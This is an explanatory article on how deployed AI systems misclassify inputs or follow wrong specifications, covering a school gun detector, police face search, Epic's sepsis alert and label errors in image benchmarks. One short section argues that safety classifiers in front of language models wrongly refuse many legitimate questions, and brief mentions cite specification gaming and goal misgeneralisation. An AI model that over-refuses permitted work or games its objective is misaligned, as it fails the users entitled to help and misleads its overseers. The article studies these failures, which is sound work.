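# Misclassification and specification errors in deployed AI systems

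## How a classifier decides, and what a specification is

Misclassification and specification errors are two ways a deployed AI system can produce a wrong result. In a misclassification, the system puts an input into the wrong class. For example, it reports a gun where there is none, or matches an innocent person's photograph to a suspect's. A specification error occurs when the system does what its rules, training labels or objective require, but its makers chose the wrong requirements. The two errors need different fixes, and many real cases involve both.

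Three recent cases show the range of these errors. In October 2025, an AI gun detector at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a bag of Doritos as a firearm, and armed police detained four teenagers, according to CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag*. Angela Lipps of Tennessee spent nearly six months in custody after a face search produced her photograph as a lead in a North Dakota bank fraud, though court records indicate she was held partly over unrelated probation violations, according to Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*. Lung and Carlson (2026) reported in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that by January 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had failed to slow or stop properly for school buses in Austin, Texas, about two dozen times by the school district's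 count, and that Waymo said none of these incidents involved a collision.

### From labelled examples to an action

A classifier is a component that assigns an input to one of a set of classes. Engineers rarely write out the rule for doing this. They collect examples, such as photographs from school cameras, and people label each one "gun" or "no gun". The engineers will later judge the classifier's output against this reference label, which may be wrong. Next, they choose a model, a formula with a very large number of adjustable values (its parameters) that turns the pixels of a photograph into a score between 0 and 1. Before training, the parameters are more or less arbitrary, and so are the scores.

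Training adjusts the parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the scores fit the labels. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes this as a gradual tweaking of the parameters. A common choice for two classes is the logarithmic loss. If *s* is the score for "gun", the loss is −ln *s* for an image labeled "gun" and −ln(1 − *s*) for an image labeled "no gun". A gun photograph therefore has a loss of 0.11 if its score is 0.9, and 2.30 if its score is 0.1. The training program averages the loss over a batch of images, calculates which direction to change each parameter to lower the average, moves each parameter a little in that direction, and repeats. Because the program works only on pixels and labels, the classifier can come to rely on any feature of the images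 that lowers the loss, whether or not that feature is part of a gun.

Somebody has to set a threshold *t* to turn the score *s* into a class, so that the software reports "gun" whenever *s* is at least *t*. Other code then turns the class into an action, such as braking a car, ringing a phone, or sending an image to a person for review. According to The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*, the software in Baltimore County searches frames from 7,000 school cameras. Staff at the vendor, Omnilert, looked at the flagged image before it went to school officials.

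The students' legal complaint puts the alert's confidence rating at 90 per cent, as IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police* reports; no court has yet ruled on the allegations. That figure can be read as a nine-in-ten chance of a gun only if somebody has checked that, among similar images with a score of 0.9, nine in ten show a gun. Face search scores are even easier to misread as probabilities. The software typically compares one face with a gallery of photographs and ranks them by similarity, so there is a best match even when the wanted person is not in the gallery. In Jacksonville, Florida, the software returned Jalil Richardson as an 85 per cent match for a man who had sold a stolen car. Richardson lived 400 miles away and his time cards showed him at work, but he still spent nearly three months in jail, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail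 After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026).

### The four outcomes

Suppose that engineers test an invented gun detector on 1,000 images, of which 100 show a gun. At the threshold they have chosen, the results come out like this:

| | Detector reports "gun" | Detector reports "no gun" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun present | 90 (correct alerts) | 10 (misses) | 100 |
| No gun present | 45 (false alarms) | 855 (correct rejections) | 900 |
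| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

A false alarm, or false positive, is a report of something that is not there. A miss, or false negative, is a failure to report something that is. Both are misclassifications, and three rates describe how often they occur:

- Sensitivity is the share of real guns that the detector reports: 90 out of 100, or 90 per cent.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless images that it reports as guns: 45 out of 900, or 5 per cent.
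- Precision is the share of its alerts that are right: 90 out of 135, or about 67 per cent.

The last two are easy to confuse. A vendor can truthfully advertise a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent while one alert in three is false, because the first figure is a share of harmless images and the second is a share of alerts. Overall accuracy is even less informative, since this detector is right on 945 images in 1,000 and a device that never reported anything would be right on 900.

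A table of this kind can also serve as a requirement. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, propose that developers of automated cars write one for each driving condition, with the error rates the model should meet. In their example, a model working in fine daytime weather should recognise 90 per cent of pedestrians as pedestrians and may mistake 20 per cent of vehicles for pedestrians. On a fine night the figures are 85 and 15 per cent, because pedestrians have priority by day and vehicles by night. The numbers only illustrate the format, but they show that a model can mistake one pedestrian in ten for a vehicle and still meet its daytime requirement. Each of those mistakes is a misclassification, but no single one shows that the model fails to meet the requirement.

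### What a specification is, and what stands in for it

In ordinary software, a specification states what the program should do. *A logical framework to model software development by multiple agents*, a 2022 paper, quotes this definition: "something is a specification when it is given correctness jurisdiction over an artefact". This means that when a program and its specification disagree, programmers revise the program, whereas scientists revise a theory that disagrees with the world. The paper acknowledges exceptions, since a specification can be mistaken or unrealistic and have to change itself.

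Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a report from the US Naval Postgraduate School, distinguish two ways of writing a specification. An extensional specification gives the relation between inputs and outputs, for example that any list of names must be returned as the same names in alphabetical order. An intensional specification gives the rules or method the program must use, as a tax code does for calculating a tax bill. With either kind, engineers can verify the system by comparing its behaviour with the specification, and validate the specification by establishing whether it captures what stakeholders want from the system.

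A pedestrian is easy to define in words as a person on foot, on or near the road. But the program's input is a grid of brightness values, perhaps millions of them, and a rule of either kind would have to pick out exactly those grids that contain a pedestrian, including a child half hidden by a parked van and a man with an umbrella seen from behind in the rain. Nobody knows how to write that rule, which is why engineers use machine learning. Kuwajima and colleagues call the limitation "essential and unavoidable" because high-performing models have too many parameters for engineers to set by hand, so the values have to come from data.

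When the rule is missing, the choice of data set and training objective implicitly defines the specification, according to Kroll and Berzins. In the invented gun detector, the examples determine which scenes the model learns from. The target, which is what the labels record, is whether a labeller saw a gun in the picture, which is close to but not the same as whether there was a gun. The objective determines how heavily each error is penalized, and the logarithmic loss above penalizes a missed gun exactly as much as an equally confident false alarm. That equal penalty came with the formula, and quite possibly nobody on the project ever decided that the two errors are equally bad.

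Rudner and Toner point out that developers of image classifiers want a model that classifies any image correctly, but ask for one that makes the fewest errors on a given set of labelled images. This proxy has worked well enough to support much of the field's progress, but Kroll and Berzins reasonably ask, "without an explicit specification, what does one validate or verify against?" Kuwajima and colleagues would treat the test data as the requirement, fixing its mix of weather, hours and places in advance to match the conditions of use. They note that developers commonly split one pool of data into training and test sets. The two sets then resemble each other, but how closely either resembles real road conditions remains unknown.

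### Ideal, design and revealed specification

The 2018 DeepMind post *Building safe artificial intelligence*, by Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues, named three kinds of specification: the ideal specification (what the designers want), the design specification (what they build into the system) and the revealed specification (what the system's behaviour shows it is doing).

Rudner and Toner explain the three specifications with the example of a robot that has to move a mug. The ideal specification is that the robot carries the mug from one place to another within a certain time, without breaking the mug or anything else. The design specification might be a mathematical expression that rewards distance from other objects and penalises slowness and a wrong final position. The revealed specification is whatever the robot does. Rudner and Toner do not point out that the expression has no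 term for the state of the mug. A robot that set the mug down in the right spot and on time, but hard enough to crack it, would incur no penalty.

Alexander (2018), in *AI and safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, wrote that such discrepancies are not unique to machine learning or even to software, and that machine learning only provides new ways to produce them. That seems right, though in practice a design specification made of a million labelled pictures is hard for anyone to survey, while a programmer can read a written one.

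A specification error, in these terms, is a gap between the ideal and the design. A misclassification shows up as a gap between the design and the revealed behaviour, provided that the design called for the right class. An observer sees only the behaviour and may not know its cause. An alert over a bag of crisps might come from a model that learned its task badly from sound labels, from labellers who marked similar blurry shapes as guns, or from a threshold that somebody set low on purpose so that people would look at doubtful images. Omnilert's spokesperson told CBS News that the system "operated as designed", since it had detected a possible threat and routed it for human review. That statement can be true of the whole chain, where sending a crisp bag for review counts as normal operation, even though the alert is a false alarm by the classifier, whose task is to find guns.

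Petricek (2017), in *Miscomputation in software*, presents the same disagreement as a classroom dialogue. In January 2016 Google Translate began translating "Russia" as "Mordor" from Ukrainian into Russian, a usage that some Ukrainians had adopted after the annexation of Crimea. One pupil denies that this was an error, because the program followed the specification of its learning algorithm. Another replies that the real specification must have been to translate accurately, and the first calls that a marketing slogan. A third suggests that the program merely received a bad input if Google's engineers only removed the offending text from the training data, but that the engineers had made a mistake in the specification if they had to change the algorithm. A fourth rightly finds it strange that the verdict should depend on the repair. The first two pupils disagree because one judges the program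 by its design specification and the other by the ideal.

### Robustness, specification and assurance

*AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), another CSET brief, uses a broader scheme that divides the unexpected failures of AI systems into three kinds. In failures of robustness, abnormal or unexpected inputs make the system malfunction. In failures of specification, the system pursues something subtly different from what its designer or operator intended. In failures of assurance, people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it runs.

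Two of their fictional illustrations concern the same software, which switches a utility's power stations on and off according to expected profit. In the first, a robustness failure, an engineer at the grid operator accidentally feeds simulated data into a public channel, and the software shuts down several plants because the data indicate a massive oversupply of energy. In the second, the utility has installed a version that discards obviously erroneous data. The inputs are accurate this time, but the software's objective has no term for wear on the turbines, and during a long heat wave it runs them so hard to increase profit that dozens break.

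The scheme does not fit misclassification neatly. Robustness failures account for some wrong classes, but a classifier also gets some ordinary inputs wrong. The invented detector above raised 45 false alarms on normal images from its own test set, and a crisp bag is an ordinary object in a school. Assurance applies to both of the other categories, since it concerns whether anybody can catch either kind of error in time.

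Two questions help tell the kinds of error apart. The first, which verification addresses, is whether the output differed from what the specification required. It can differ even when the specification was sound. Google DeepMind (2022) describes AI agents that competently pursue the wrong goal after training with a correct specification. The second question, which validation addresses, is whether the specification required the right thing. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), also at DeepMind, describe the extreme case, which they call specification gaming, where behaviour satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome.

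Another of Arnold and Toner's fictional examples shows why both questions matter. A company trains its driverless taxis to brake when they detect a human face close to the windscreen. City buses then start carrying advertisements with Bruce Springsteen's face on them, and the taxis brake abruptly beside the buses, causing thousands of collisions. Arnold and Toner classify this as a robustness failure, in which the software mistook an unexpected input for a pedestrian. But the engineers had specified a face detector, and the advertisements did contain faces. On that reading, the detector worked as specified, and the error was in specifying faces when the taxi needed to brake for people.

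## Misclassification in use: thresholds, rare events and false alarms

A classifier can score well in testing and still produce mostly false alarms in use, usually because its target is much rarer in use than in the test examples. In testing, 67 per cent of the alerts from the invented gun detector described above were correct, but a tenth of the test images showed a gun, and no school's cameras record guns that often.

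### Precision depends on the base rate

The base rate *b* is the share of inputs that really belong to the class. Suppose a detector with sensitivity *s* and false-alarm rate *f* examines *N* images. Of these, *bN* show a gun, and the detector reports *sbN* of them. The other (1 − *b*)*N* images show no gun, and it reports *f*(1 − *b*)*N* of those as well. *N* appears in every term and cancels out, so the share of alarms that are true is:

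precision = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

For the invented detector, *b* is 0.1, *s* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.05, which gives a precision of 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045), or 67 per cent. If only one image in 1,000 shows a gun, the same detector's precision drops below 2 per cent, even though its sensitivity and false-alarm rate are the same as in the test.

A far better detector has the same problem when guns are rarer. In another invented case, one image in a million shows a gun, the detector's sensitivity is 95 per cent, and it wrongly reports one harmless image in 100,000. Among 100 million images, it reports 95 of the 100 that show a gun and about 1,000 harmless ones. Only 95 of its 1,095 alarms, or about 9 per cent, are true, although it is right on 99.999 per cent of all images. For half of its alarms to be true, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million, roughly the base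 rate.

The number of false alarms also depends on how many inputs a system checks. If software checked one frame a minute from each of 7,000 cameras (the number in Baltimore County) during an eight-hour day, it would check 3.36 million frames. A false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 would then produce about 34 false alarms a day. The sampling rate is an assumption, and real systems may check many more frames.

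### The Epic sepsis alert

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a leading cause of death among hospital patients, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Andrew Wong and colleagues published the best-known evaluation of that first version in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. Their retrospective cohort study compared scores the software had already computed with what later happened to the patients. It covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, and sepsis occurred in about 7 per cent of stays. At the alert threshold they examined, the model had a sensitivity of 33 per cent and a specificity of 83 per cent. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom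 the model does not flag, so the false-alarm rate was 17 per cent. The model flagged 18 per cent of stays, and its precision was 12 per cent.

The formula reproduces these results. With *b* = 0.066, *s* = 0.33 and *f* = 0.17, true alarms come to 2.2 per cent of all stays and false alarms to 15.9 per cent. Together they make up the 18 per cent of stays that the model flagged, and 12 per cent of the alarms were true. The model missed two thirds of the sepsis cases. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a later study of two emergency departments in Texas, cites the 33 and 12 per cent figures among its reasons for testing the model in other settings.

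Those results apply to the original version of the model, and Epic released a second version in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the new version combines many decision trees, and Epic's customers train it on local data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) cites Epic's count that 731 hospitals used the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues followed 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems after the new version went live. For each system, they picked the threshold at which the model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

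| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| False-alarm rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Score needed for an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |

The second version is clearly better than the original, which had a precision of 7 to 14 per cent at the same sensitivity in the same hospitals. But between three in four and seven in eight of the new alerts are still false. MetroHealth's false-alarm rate was a third of Oregon's, yet its alerts were correct less often because sepsis was less than a third as common among its patients. The bottom row of the table shows that a score of 30 would trigger an alert in Michigan and Oregon but not at Emory or MetroHealth.

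These figures count each patient once. The model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, and precision is much lower if an evaluation counts every score. Wong and colleagues estimate that staff would have to manage 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that begins within 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found a precision of 14.5 per cent per hospital stay but about 4 per cent per score, or roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. A hospital can silence repeat alerts for eight hours after the first, which reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make them more accurate.

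Two features of the 2026 study limit how well it measures missed cases. It left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using the scores at that stage. These patients made up 10 to 30 per cent of sepsis cases, depending on the site. The study also counted a case only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so sepsis that nobody noticed or treated is not included among the misses.

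### Choosing a threshold by cost

Whether 13 per cent precision is acceptable depends on the cost of each error. Suppose that the probability of sepsis in a patient is *p*, that a false alarm costs *F* and that a miss costs *M*. If staff act on the alert, they waste *F* whenever the patient has no sepsis, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. If they do nothing, the expected cost is *pM*. Acting is cheaper when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, and rearranging this gives the threshold:

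*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss is as bad as a false alarm, staff should act when the probability is above 50 per cent. If a miss is 99 times as bad, they should act at anything above 1 per cent, and most of their alarms may then be false by design. In Michigan, where 13 per cent of alerts were right, responding to all of them is better on average than ignoring them if a missed case is at least 6.7 times as bad as an unnecessary check. Most doctors would probably put the ratio higher.

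The formula treats the harm from a false alarm as fixed, but the twentieth false alarm of a shift can do more harm than the first if nurses have begun to ignore the alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* warns that 24 false alerts for each true one would probably be unsustainable in routine care.

It also needs a real probability, and a score that matched the true probability in testing can be wrong in use. Suppose that one in ten of all the invented detector's test images showed a gun, and that nine in ten of those with a score of 0.9 did. If only one image in 1,000 shows a gun in use, the same score corresponds to a probability of 7.5 per cent, even if the guns and the harmless objects look exactly as they did in the test.

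Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), by the UK's national measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), shows this in a test of the Cognitec software that British police use to search custody photographs in the Police National Database. The test used photographs of 401 volunteers and a gallery of about 180,000 images. A hit means the software returned the right person when that person was in the gallery, and a false positive means it returned somebody when the person was not there.

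| Threshold | Hits | Misses | Searches with a false positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 32.6% |

The zero in the top row comes from 3,914 searches with clear photographs, so false positives could still occur at 0.90. Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.70 removes nearly all the misses, but a third of the searches for absent people then return a false match. A better model would reduce both kinds of error, but with this one the police can only trade one against the other by changing the threshold.

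The choice also depends on whose interests count. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully pressed to use a system known to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. An empty list of candidates plainly hinders a detective, while much of the harm from a false candidate falls on the person wrongly identified. Developers of automated cars face a similar choice, and Uber's engineers programmed a test car to delay braking briefly so that it would not brake for false alarms.

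### Safety classifiers in front of language models

Companies that offer large language models run classifiers that block or redirect requests that look dangerous, such as those for help with biological weapons. Almost everybody who uses these services has a harmless purpose, so the base rate of dangerous requests is very low.

Anthropic's paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that the company's classifiers raised the share of ordinary traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it acknowledged that the classifiers sometimes flag normal content, but said it had cut false positives by a factor of ten since first describing them. Users whose conversations the classifiers interrupted could continue with an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) put the refusal rate of a newer design at 0.05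 per cent of production traffic.

The company made all of these measurements itself. Even the lowest figure is compatible with very poor precision. If one request in 100,000 were dangerous (an invented figure) and the classifier stopped every one of them, only one refusal in 50 would involve a dangerous request. The other 49 would involve legitimate questions, likely drawn disproportionately from fields such as biology, where ordinary questions look most like dangerous ones.

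### Searching a gallery of faces

Unlocking a phone with a face takes one comparison, between the person holding the phone and the owner's stored image. A police search compares a face with every photograph in a gallery, and each comparison could produce a false match. If comparisons with the wrong person produce false matches at a rate *f*, searching a gallery of *N* photographs gives about *Nf* false matches. At a rate of one in a million, searching 19 million photographs gives about 19 false matches.

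The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main public tests of face recognition. Its *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the probability that a search returns at least one false match as 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, where *f* is the probability that a single comparison produces a false match and *N* is the number of entries in the gallery being searched. This is because a search avoids a false match only if all *N* comparisons score below the threshold. When *Nf* is small, the probability is close to *Nf*. For example, it is 0.18 when *Nf* = 0.2. NIST cautions that a significant minority of algorithms do not follow this formula. Some adjust their scores to the gallery, and their false-positive rate stays about the same as the gallery grows.

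The size of the gallery affects how far the British results apply to police work. NPL used about 180,000 images, while the Police National Database holds more than 19 million custody photographs, according to Wilding and Boffey. If the Cognitec software makes one independent comparison per photograph, a threshold that gave false positives in 0.2 per cent of test searches would give them in roughly 19 per cent of searches of the full database. This estimate is rough because the software may adjust its scores, the police gallery has a different mix of people, and crime-scene pictures are often worse than the volunteers' photographs.

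Many police searches use no threshold. The software returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, and officers look through them. In NPL's test without a threshold, the top candidate was the right person in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, or 99.9 per cent. But this figure covers only searches for people who were in the gallery. For anybody else, every candidate on the list is wrong. If the culprit is in the gallery in half of cases, even a perfect algorithm will put an innocent person at the top of the list in the other half, and that person will resemble the culprit because the software selects for resemblance.

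Grother (2026), the scientist who presents NIST's face tests, said in the talk *Face Recognition* that face search succeeds every time if the algorithm is a recent and leading one, the person is in the database, the stored photograph is not too old, and the image is unmanipulated and of reasonable quality. An investigator can judge the quality of the picture but usually cannot know whether the person is in the database.

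### Error rates by demographic group

NPL also broke down its results by ethnicity, sex and age. The table gives false positives at a threshold of 0.80 and hits at 0.90 because NPL tested the differences for statistical significance at those settings.

| Group | Searches with a false positive (0.80) | Hits (0.90) |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.0% | 90.5% |
| White women | 0.1% | 92.1% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 99.0% |
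| Asian women | 3.0% | 96.9% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 83.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 90.1% |

The overall rate of 2.7 per cent describes none of these groups well. The rate for White people as a whole was 0.04 per cent, with an equally large standard error, so any statement that Black people's rate is "137 times higher" would be based on almost no White false positives. The two rates clearly differ, however. The difference between Black women and Black men was also statistically significant, as was the higher rate among people under 42.

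The people at risk in this kind of search are those whose photographs are in the gallery. False candidates usually belong to the same group as the person the police are looking for, so who is falsely matched also depends on whom the police search for. The National Physical Laboratory calculated who would appear as the top false candidate at a threshold of 0.70. Black women would make up 37 per cent of these candidates if there were equal numbers of searches for each group, but 9 per cent if searches followed the pattern of arrests in England and Wales. In the second case, White men would make up 29 per cent and Asian men 27 per cent.

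NPL tested old software, which Cognitec released in 2020 and has updated several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office has a different algorithm, from Idemia, for its planned national service. It showed no significant demographic variation in NPL's tests, finding every person and returning no false positives in any group over a range of thresholds, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. This is strong evidence that large demographic differences are avoidable, at least with good photographs and a gallery of moderate size.

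NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, describes a test of many more algorithms, using border photographs of about 350,000 people from four regions of birth. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that 0.2 per cent of searches for Eastern European women who are not in the database give a false positive, and measures the other groups at the same threshold. For one algorithm, the rate for East Asian women is about 200 times as high, which implies a false positive in about 40 per cent of searches. For another, the rate for West African women is about 19 times as high. A third algorithm keeps every group within three times the Eastern European women's rate.

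Part of the gap arises because the gallery contains 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women, which creates more chances of a false match for East Asian women. NIST also estimates the false match rate per comparison, which accounts for this difference. By that measure, the rate for West African women is about 4 times the rate for Eastern European women with one algorithm and about 60 times with another. A buyer who doesn't know which algorithm a system uses therefore learns little from general statements about face recognition.

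According to NIST, false positives are more common for Asian and African faces, for women, and for the old and the very young, with some exceptions. Misses vary much less between groups. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes the two errors to different causes. Misses depend strongly on image quality, which suffers, for example, when a photographer underexposes dark skin. False positives occur even with excellent photographs, mainly because faces are anatomically similar. Another cause is training data with too few people from a group, which leaves the algorithm less able to tell members of that group apart.

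NIST advises operators to set the threshold based on the group with the most false positives. The stricter threshold protects that group but causes more misses for everyone, because a system usually cannot change its threshold according to who is in the photograph.

### Why an average does not give one person's risk

Errors cluster in particular kinds of input, such as photographs of certain demographic groups. NIST's slides include a face-recognition algorithm with a nominal false-match rate of about one in 33,000. When it compared photographs of different Nigerian women over 65, the rate was about one in 72. For Polish men aged 20 to 35, it was about one in 16,000. An advertised average could be correct and still understate the risk to one of those women more than four hundredfold.

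Misses also cluster in certain groups of people. Changes in appearance cause many of them, so teenagers are hard to recognise years later. Grother reports that a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI, which sells face search to the police, missed 15.5 per cent of women and 22.3 per cent of men whose stored photographs dated from their early teens, ten years before the search. Face recognition works best on people between 30 and 60.

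A group's false-positive rate is an average over its members. The 60 Black women in the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) test account for roughly 590 of the searches for absent people. If each search had carried the same independent risk, the standard error on their 9.9 per cent rate would be about 1.2 percentage points. NPL reports 2.6 points, which suggests that some women's photographs drew false matches repeatedly while others drew hardly any. In the extreme case, a comparison between the test's one pair of identical twins scored as high as two photographs of the same person usually do. NPL left that comparison out of its false-positive rates.

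Repeating a classification gives much less reassurance than it appears to, because errors tend to recur on similar images. If a detector wrongly reported 5 per cent of harmless images, requiring two reports in a row would cut false alarms to 0.25 per cent only if the errors were independent. The next frame from a school camera shows the same object in the same hand under the same light, so whatever misled the model is probably still there. If the image is identical, a model with no random element gives the same score every time.

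The sepsis figures from Michigan show how strongly false alerts can cluster in the same patients. In hospital stays without sepsis, about 4 per cent of individual scores were above the threshold, and the median patient received 93 scores. If those errors had been independent, a patient with 93 scores would have had a 98 per cent chance of at least one false alert, and even a patient with 19 scores would have had a 54 per cent chance. But the model falsely flagged only 17 per cent of patients without sepsis. Because the errors recurred in this minority, another high score 15 minutes later for one of these patients is weak evidence that the first was right.

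A second model trained on different data is a better check to the extent that it makes mistakes on different inputs from the first. Measuring how much it helps requires testing both models on the same cases, because multiplying their separate error rates assumes that their errors are independent, which they may not be.

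## Specification errors: wrong labels, wrong targets, missing classes and conflicting rules

A system has a specification error when its rules, labels, target or objective don't match what people intended. To distinguish this from a misclassification, one can ask whether a model that made no errors by its own labels and objective, on any input it will ever receive, would still do the wrong thing. If so, the specification is at fault. If not, the specification is sound and the real model failed to meet it.

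In the invented gun detector example, careful labellers would mark a picture of a crisp bag "no gun", and a flawless model would give the same answer, so a real detector that reports the bag has misclassified it. But if the school employs an armed officer, the flawless model would correctly report his pistol every time he walked past a camera, even though nobody wanted those alerts.

The thought experiment has to cover every input in use, because a model can match all the labels in a test set and still fail on the next picture. "The labels" also has to mean the answers the labelling procedure would usually give. If tired labellers mislabel one picture in 50 at random, their mistakes largely cancel out over a large training set, and a model can still learn the right rule. But if their instructions tell them to mark toy pistols as guns, collecting a million more labels will repeat the error.

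Hollander (2025), in *Spec bugs*, considers specification errors perhaps the biggest killer in AI-based autonomy. However, he gives no count, and his company, Foretellix, sells tools for testing automated vehicles. Such errors arise in at least five ways, and several can affect one system at once.

### Wrong and contested labels

In training, a model that reproduces a systematic labelling mistake gets a lower loss than one that gives the right answer. If the test labels contain the same mistake, the wrong answer also counts as correct in testing.

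*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) reports an audit of ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. A program flagged the labels that disagreed most with a trained model's predictions. Five paid online workers then reviewed each flagged example, or a sample of them in the two largest sets, and the researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. On average, at least 3.3 per cent of the labels in a set were wrong. The rate ranged from 0.15 per cent for a set of handwritten digits to about 10 per cent for a set of quick sketches. In ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes long used to compare image classifiers, the workers confirmed 2,916 errors among 50,000 labels, or about 6 per cent.

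That method misses any error the program does not flag. Experts therefore reviewed 1,934 ImageNet pictures, spending an average of 67 seconds on each, compared with five for the online workers. They found problems with 16 per cent of the labels the program had not flagged, so Northcutt and colleagues estimated that the true error rate was closer to 20 per cent. In more than half of these additional cases, the picture fitted both the given label and another one, so the higher estimate includes many labels that are incomplete but not false.

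Northcutt and colleagues also compared 34 trained models. Removing the label errors hardly changed the overall ranking, but on the mislabelled pictures alone the order nearly reversed. NASNet, a large network, ranked first against the original labels and 29th against the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. The researchers suggest that larger models may be better at learning the labellers' systematic mistakes. Part of the reversal may come from the method, because the corrected label on those pictures was always the one predicted by another network, ResNet-50, and similar networks tend to make similar predictions.

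In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) checked how many of a strong model's apparent errors were real. A panel of five people reviewed 676 ImageNet pictures on which the model disagreed with the accepted answers. In 298 cases, or 44 per cent, the panel found no clear mistake by the model, because its answer was acceptable, the picture was ambiguous, or the label was wrong. For example, one picture labelled "dough" showed an unbaked bagel, and the model had called it a bagel. About 40 per cent of the other 378 were major mistakes, meaning that they would be obvious to anyone who knew the classes. Because the panel reviewed only disagreements, it could not find cases where the label was wrong and the model had learnt the same wrong answer.

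In the most thorough audit so far, described in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), seven trained annotators rechecked all 50,000 ImageNet pictures in the set. They judged about 12 per cent of the original labels wrong. They also found that a third of the pictures show objects from more than one class, although ImageNet gives each picture a single label, typically the search term that retrieved it. Some errors were easy to correct, such as a suspension bridge labelled "pier", but others took research. The annotators changed one label from "Saharan horned viper" to "sidewinder" after tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

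With the new labels, the measured accuracy of models trained on ImageNet rises by up to 1.2 per cent, and that of general-purpose models that handle both text and images rises by 5 to 6 per cent. The new scoring is more lenient because it accepts any valid label. But the larger rise for the general-purpose models also suggests that the models trained on ImageNet had learnt some of its labelling patterns, and that correct answers from the general-purpose models were being scored as wrong under the old labels.

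*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) used these new labels to examine the pictures that are hardest for classifiers. All 66 classifiers in one test failed on the same 1,892 pictures. Among those with a settled new annotation, 61 per cent had a wrong original label, compared with 11 per cent of the whole set. Only 11 per cent were correctly labelled photographs of a single object in which no model named anything present, the kind a researcher collecting hard pictures would want.

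Even careful people disagree about which labels are wrong. Guo compared the new annotation with an independent one from 2020. ImageNet's error rate is 11.1 per cent in the new annotation and 15.7 per cent in the older one, and the two agree on whether the label is right for 86 per cent of pictures. These figures imply that both annotations mark the label as wrong for only about 6 per cent of pictures. A measured error rate therefore depends heavily on who judges the labels.

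Similar problems occur in data closer to use. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) gives an example from the Cityscapes data set of street scenes, in which the reviewed answer for a single object is 76 per cent "person", 5 per cent "rider" and 20 per cent "can't solve". A label that records only the most popular answer gives the model no information about that doubt. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes an audit of MedCalc, a test of whether language models can calculate medical scores from patients' notes. An AI auditor flagged 279 of the 1,047 answers, or 27 per cent, as likely errors. In an initial check, reviewers agreed with it in all seven cases they examined. This is encouraging, but seven cases are too few to confirm the rate.

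### A convenient target in place of the real one

Labels can be accurate and still record the wrong quantity. Engineers often have no measurements of the quantity that matters, so they train a model to predict a proxy target that they can measure. The best-documented case comes from American health care.

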